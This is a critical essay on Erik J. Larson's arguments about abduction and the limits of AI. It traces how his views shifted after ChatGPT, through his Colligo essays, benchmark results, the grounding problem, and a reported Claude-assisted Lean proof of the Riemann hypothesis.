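The third premise has a different weakness. Larson told TechTalks that the three kinds of inference are "formally distinct", so two of them can't combine to make the third. But a computer learns from examples by following fixed rules, so if formal distinctness were an obstacle, machine learning would be impossible too. Larson can claim at most that nobody had yet found rules that would produce abduction, which is the fourth premise again. He didn't expect general intelligence from hybrids, but he didn't regard them as useless. He was combining GPT-3, an early large language model, with stores of structured facts to improve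 search and question answering.

Hasselberger attacks the first premise from the opposite side, arguing that abduction is not enough. To follow *Othello*, a reader has to understand love, jealousy and betrayal, and people understand these partly because they matter in their own lives. A machine could be excellent at forming hypotheses and still not care about anything. Larson told FARSIGHT that he had almost completely avoided sentience in the book because he didn't have much to say about it, and he told Mind Matters News (2021) that he wanted an argument for computer scientists that the public could also follow. That limit is sensible for an engineer, but if Hasselberger is right, a theory of abduction wouldn't be enough for AGI in Larson's sense, which includes real conversation.

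The Independent Institute's reviewer points out that Larson promises in his subtitle to explain why computers *can't* think as people do, but shows at most that they *don't*. Larson has conceded the main point. He told FARSIGHT that since nature produced general intelligence, people should eventually be able to do so too.

But he also thought that it wasn't close, which doesn't follow from the lack of a known path, because an unknown path may be short. Larson discussed the unpredictability of invention with the podcaster Moritz in *The Myth of AI with Erik J Larson*. If breakthroughs are unpredictable, nobody can be confident that one is decades away.

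The fourth premise also assumes that someone has to understand abduction before a machine can do it, but machine learning often doesn't require that kind of understanding. Even Larson and Hughes's 2005 program learned to pick out employers without anyone writing down the rule. The reinforcement-learning pioneer Richard Sutton argues that researchers should rely on general methods that improve with more data and computing power. Larson answered that such methods can draw only conclusions already in the data, whereas people routinely go beyond what they have seen.

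That reply assumes that a system trained on enough data can't acquire the ability to go beyond that data. FARSIGHT's interviewer asked Larson whether intelligence might emerge from sheer complexity, as surface tension does when there are enough water molecules. Larson found the question interesting but said he had no strong scientific position on it.

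## Colligo and his views since the arrival of large language models

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, about a year and a half after *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* came out. It ran on a large language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and it could hold the sort of conversation that Larson had expected machines to fail at. He developed his response in magazine essays and in his newsletter, Colligo, where he wrote in July 2026 that language models had answered the hard questions in his book.

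### The newsletter and its backers

Larson launched Colligo, Latin for "I gather together", in August 2023. In his first post, which Mind Matters' *Against the Tyranny of Data* (2023) quotes at length, he promised to show the problems with a data-driven world and to assemble a "richer humanistic picture". He argued against "dataism", the historian Yuval Noah Harari's word for the view that everything is data, including people. Larson thinks this view is either trivially true or almost certainly false. He also objects that, because data is always an input to something else, people who see themselves as data will end up seeing themselves as inputs too.

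Reletter's directory entry *Colligo* lists 159 issues of the newsletter, roughly one a week, and hundreds of paying subscribers. In the spring of 2026 Larson wrote about the differences between data, facts, evidence and knowledge, and described language models as privately governed systems that increasingly determine what people can ask. He has a second newsletter for book reviews, which SideStack's *Larson Reviews* describes as an offshoot of Colligo.

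Larson disclosed in his first post that the Thiel Foundation had given him a two-year grant to work on a second book. The foundation belongs to Peter Thiel, who had endorsed his first book. Larson also lists fellowships at the Institute for Advanced Studies in Culture, a research centre at the University of Virginia that publishes The Hedgehog Review, and with the Discovery Institute's Technology and Democracy Project. The Discovery Institute is a Seattle think tank best known for promoting intelligent design. Biologists overwhelmingly reject intelligent design's claim that living things show evidence of a designer.

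The Discovery Institute also publishes Mind Matters and runs COSM, a technology conference where Larson spoke in 2021. Its coverage can make him sound more absolute than he is. In Mind Matters' *Harvard U Press Computer Science Author Gives AI a Reality Check* (2021), the institute's Casey Luskin summarized the talk as a claim that computers will never achieve AI. But according to Luskin's report, Larson claimed that general AI is "doomed to failure" without a fundamental innovation.

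### Why induction worked on text

In *Back to the Fifties*, an essay published in *American Affairs* in autumn 2023, Larson gave an early explanation of ChatGPT's success. He thinks progress has slowed while talk about it has sped up. He cites figures from the energy scientist Vaclav Smil, which show that the highest number of transistors on a chip rose from 1.9 billion in 2008 to 23.6 billion in 2018, when Moore's Law would have predicted 60 billion. (This prediction assumes a doubling every two years. Larson gives the law as a doubling every year, which would have meant nearly 2 trillion.) Chip progress did slow, but this didn't hold AI back much, because companies bought far more chips.

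Larson compares this concentration of computing power to that of the 1950s, when an IBM 701 cost $750,000 and only governments and large companies could afford one. Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI looked to him like the same arrangement. He borrows the eighteenth-century Italian philosopher Giambattista Vico's theory that nations rise, fall back into old mistakes and start again from a slightly better place.

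The essay's account of language models is more original. Induction fails when the future doesn't resemble the past. Larson suggests that the web contains so much of what people write that a model trained on it has something close to a "closed world". Someone who has seen a thousand white swans may still meet a black one, unless those are all the swans there are. A road is an open world, with debris and half-hidden signs that no training set covers. He therefore expected induction to work well on text and badly in self-driving cars. He also saw nothing with basic common sense "on the horizon".

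This was already a large change from the book, in which everyday language was his main example of something too open-ended for induction. The explanation is also only partial, because people constantly type sentences that nobody has written before, and a model that responds sensibly to a new one has done more than look up an example it has already seen.

### "After AI"

In *After AI*, published on Colligo in July 2026, Larson wrote that AI had made a "quantum jump" in capability, and had done so in his own field, language processing. Besides faster hardware, he credited two ideas, backpropagation and attention. Backpropagation, which is decades old, adjusts a neural network in small steps to reduce its errors. Attention comes from a 2017 paper by Google researchers. Earlier networks read a sentence one step at a time and tended to lose the connections between words far apart, whereas attention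 lets a model relate all the words to one another at once.

Larson calls the attention mechanism "a tweak". It removed a restriction, and companies then added enormous computing power and nearly everything people had written online. He had hoped that machines would learn to converse because somebody had discovered how people do it. But he writes that "We didn't learn anything interesting about ourselves" and that cognitive science gained nothing.

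The claim goes too far, though his disappointment is easy to understand after two decades of work on meaning. Researchers did learn that a program can get a great deal of apparent common sense from text alone. Bar-Hillel had thought the facts behind common sense were practically infinite, so it's an interesting discovery about language that so many of them can be recovered from what people write, even if children learn them some other way.

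### How the book's questions fared

Many of Larson's hard questions were about pronouns. In an example from Luskin's report on the 2021 talk, a speaker tells an audience that computers can do impressive things but "they" will never achieve AI, where "they" means the computers. If the sentence instead ends by saying that they will be sorry if they bought one of this year's models, "they" means the audience. The grammar barely changes, so a reader has to know who buys computers. Researchers call such pairs Winograd schemas, after the computer scientist Terry Winograd.

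By 2019, two years before the book, language models tuned on problems of this kind were getting more than 90% of the standard set right, as Kocijan, Davis and colleagues recount in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022). Larson still had some grounds for doubt. Sakaguchi and colleagues made a larger set for *WinoGrande* (2019) and filtered out questions that a program could answer from word associations. The best models scored at most 79% on it, against 94% for people. GPT-4 later scored 87.5%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023).

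Success on the book's own sentences is weaker evidence, because a model may have read the book, including Larson's explanations of the answers. He says that Anthropic took the book for training and that he is part of a class action against the company. He doesn't name the case, but it is probably the one over pirated books that Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. The settlement received final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (November 2026). If it is that case, his place in the class would show that Anthropic had a pirated copy of the book, but not that it trained a model on it. Larson doesn't use this to dismiss the models' answers, which he calls impressive.

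### Which premises survive

Larson doesn't go back through the book's argument in "After AI", so his present position has to be pieced together from his 2026 essays.

| Claim in the book | Larson's position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Existing methods will keep failing at conversation and hard language questions | Given up |
| Understanding language requires abduction | Unclear: he grants that models give good answers but denies that they understand |
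| Machine learning is a form of induction | Kept |
| Induction and deduction can't produce abduction | Not withdrawn |
| Nobody has a theory of how people form hypotheses | Kept, and now his main complaint |
| There is no known path to AGI | Kept |

These positions are hard to reconcile. If language models answer the book's questions by induction, and induction can't produce abduction (reasoning to a hypothesis that would explain an observation), then answering those questions never required abduction. Larson can reply that answering a question isn't the same as understanding it. But in the book he used wrong answers as evidence that machines didn't understand, so right answers would seem to be some evidence that they do.

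The concession is also bigger than his tone suggests. The Independent Institute's reviewer observed that Larson practically equated understanding natural language with human-level AI. Once machines could converse, he needed another way to describe what they lacked.

### Prediction, proof and the Riemann hypothesis

Larson thinks one thing large language models lack is a concern for truth. His argument in *5 More Mistakes About AI* (April 2026) starts from an old mathematical objection to neural networks. Training adjusts a network in small steps to reduce its errors, and it can get stuck before reaching the lowest possible error. Some rival methods, such as support vector machines, are guaranteed to find the best solution to their training problem. Neural networks did better anyway, because a very large network has many solutions that are good enough. But for a language model, a good solution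 is one that predicts the next word well, and a probable sentence can be false. Larson concludes that prediction without explanation won't lead to AGI.

He is right that probability doesn't guarantee truth, but a program can combine a model that makes suggestions with another program that checks them. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, produced that way. Alpöge had found it with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Alpöge guided the approach but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*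 (November 2026).

This looks like a counterexample to the book. In Larson's terms, Claude performs induction and Lean performs deduction, and together they did something mathematicians had failed to do for 167 years. Searching for a proof also resembles abduction. The mathematician starts with the desired conclusion and, without being given a list of candidates, looks for a statement that would imply it, then tries to prove that statement.

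Larson published "After AI" four months before the proof, but his April essays suggest how he might respond to it. In them he says that benchmarks are closed worlds, with problems and scoring rules fixed in advance, and mathematics is similar in some ways. Riemann had supplied the hypothesis, a person had chosen the approach, and Lean could verify definitively whether each step was valid. Someone wondering why a street is wet has no comparable way to check an explanation, and the evidence may be misleading.

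That answer applies better to checking the proof than to searching for it, because Lean can reject a bad step but can't propose a good one, and the number of possible steps is unlimited. The proof is therefore strong evidence against the idea that machines can't come up with useful hypotheses that nobody has listed for them. It leaves more doubt about whether they can explain untidy facts in the world.

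Larson's own example from natural science is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. In a series of essays for Mind Matters, he grants that it works very well for proteins that settle into a single shape, but argues that it struggles with those that don't, because its training data consisted of proteins that fold neatly. That would be the same failure of induction that he expects of self-driving cars. But predicting a protein's shape doesn't explain why the protein takes it, so AlphaFold is weak evidence about abduction either way.

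### Grounding and benchmarks

Larson now relies more on what philosophers call the grounding problem, which is how a word or symbol comes to refer to something in the world. He gives the example of how a thought about a cup can be about the particular cup on his kitchen table. Larson (2026), in *The Top 5 Misconceptions About AI Right Now*, argues that AI companies have "routed around" this problem instead of solving it. Text is a record made by people who had already connected their words to things. A model learns the patterns in that record but never has to pick out a cup, keep track of it as the view changes, or find out what happens when it falls. Infants do all of this and learn from far less data.

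He predicts that models will therefore do worse on slightly unfamiliar physical situations, such as a container with an odd opening. This prediction is useful because anyone can test it. His claim that ungrounded AI is why self-driving cars "don't work" is weaker, because driverless taxis were already carrying passengers in several American cities when he wrote it. They still get into trouble in unusual situations, as he had warned in 2023.

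His other argument, in "5 More Mistakes", is that a high test score shows competence under particular conditions, and that there is no agreed theory of intelligence that would let anyone infer a general ability from it. This is a sound warning, but Larson doesn't apply it evenly. Mind Matters summed up one of his earlier essays as showing that ARC, a set of visual puzzles designed by the AI researcher François Chollet to test reasoning on unfamiliar problems, "proves we're not on a path to AGI". By April 2026 scores on ARC had risen sharply, and he put this down to researchers teaching to the test. By the same reasoning, the earlier low scores couldn't have shown that AGI was far away.

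### Resistance and regulation

Larson has reviewed several books by critics of the technology industry. In August 2025, he reviewed the economist Robert Skidelsky's *Mindless* for the Los Angeles Review of Books (Mind Matters, *Erik J. Larson Reviews Sobering Recent Book on AI Shaping Society*, 2025). That October, in "The Return of the Luddites", he reviewed *The AI Con*, in which the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna urge readers to resist the industry's hype and its plans.

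He sympathizes with this movement but has little hope for it. In "After AI" he calls its members smart and well-meaning, and compares them to the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s, because both were reacting to real threats. But almost everyone who writes anything now seems to use a language model. He recalls that Nicholas Carr once asked in The Atlantic whether Google was making people stupid, and says hardly anyone would take up that fight today. He expects the same indifference to AI, and expects regulation to amount to "token restraints".

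Popularity doesn't reliably predict whether governments will regulate a technology, though. Nearly everyone drives, and governments still imposed seat belts and emission limits. The European Union has also gone beyond token gestures with its AI Act of 2024, which bans some uses of AI and allows fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. Larson could fairly answer that such measures don't address his main worry, that people are losing skills and agency by relying on the machines.

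### Augmentation

Larson proposes augmentation, which means designing AI to extend human judgment instead of replacing or imitating it. This is the subject of his next book, *Augmented Human Intelligence*, with the venture investor Chee-We Ng. According to the publisher's description, Larson and Ng argue that intelligence comes from dealing with the world, guided by goals, feedback and a sense of what is relevant. They think current models have none of these, so people should supply them and the software should help.

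CycSecure, the network-security program he worked on two decades earlier, illustrates the difference. It showed an administrator what to fix and why, rather than patching machines itself. The administrator could check the reasoning and might know, for example, that a machine was about to be scrapped.

Larson makes the economic case in "5 More Mistakes" with the story of the Oakland A's, a baseball team that won games cheaply by using statistics its rivals ignored. The A's lost this advantage once every team used the statistics, and Larson expects the same of AI. In one controlled experiment, programmers using the assistant GitHub Copilot finished a task about 55% faster, but he expects the better programmers to stand out as before if everyone has it. He therefore concludes that fears of mass unemployment are mistaken.

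The baseball story supports only part of that. It explains why a company gains no lasting edge from a tool its competitors also have, but it doesn't show that they will all keep their staff, since every company could use it to do the same work with fewer people. Augmentation also depends on the person continuing to contribute. Alpöge's part in the Riemann proof fits Larson's picture well early on, when a mathematician was directing the search, but much less well near the end.

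Larson and Ng's book seems not to be out yet. MIT Press had given them a contract by January 2025. A bookseller's listing, based on a data file from April 2026, gave a length of 240 pages and a publication date of 27 October 2026. In July Larson wrote that January now looked likely. Another shop lists the book for 11 May 2027. Larson's date is more recent than the October one and comes from an author, but the May date may reflect a further delay.

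### Present work

Larson wrote in "After AI" that the two books contain nearly everything he wants to say about AI for now. He plans to review a book every month or two in Larson Reviews, and is considering a history of big ideas that would start with the Big Bang. He also publishes a quarterly magazine, Way Out, about using small-scale technology to live more independently. Its model is the Whole Earth Catalog. "Back to the Fifties" describes the catalog's founder, Stewart Brand, as someone who saw that computers could free people from large organisations.

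In September 2026 Larson founded the Larson Institute for Intelligence and Agency, a forum for research and ideas about artificial and human intelligence and "the future of agency". Its website also carries some of his current writing.
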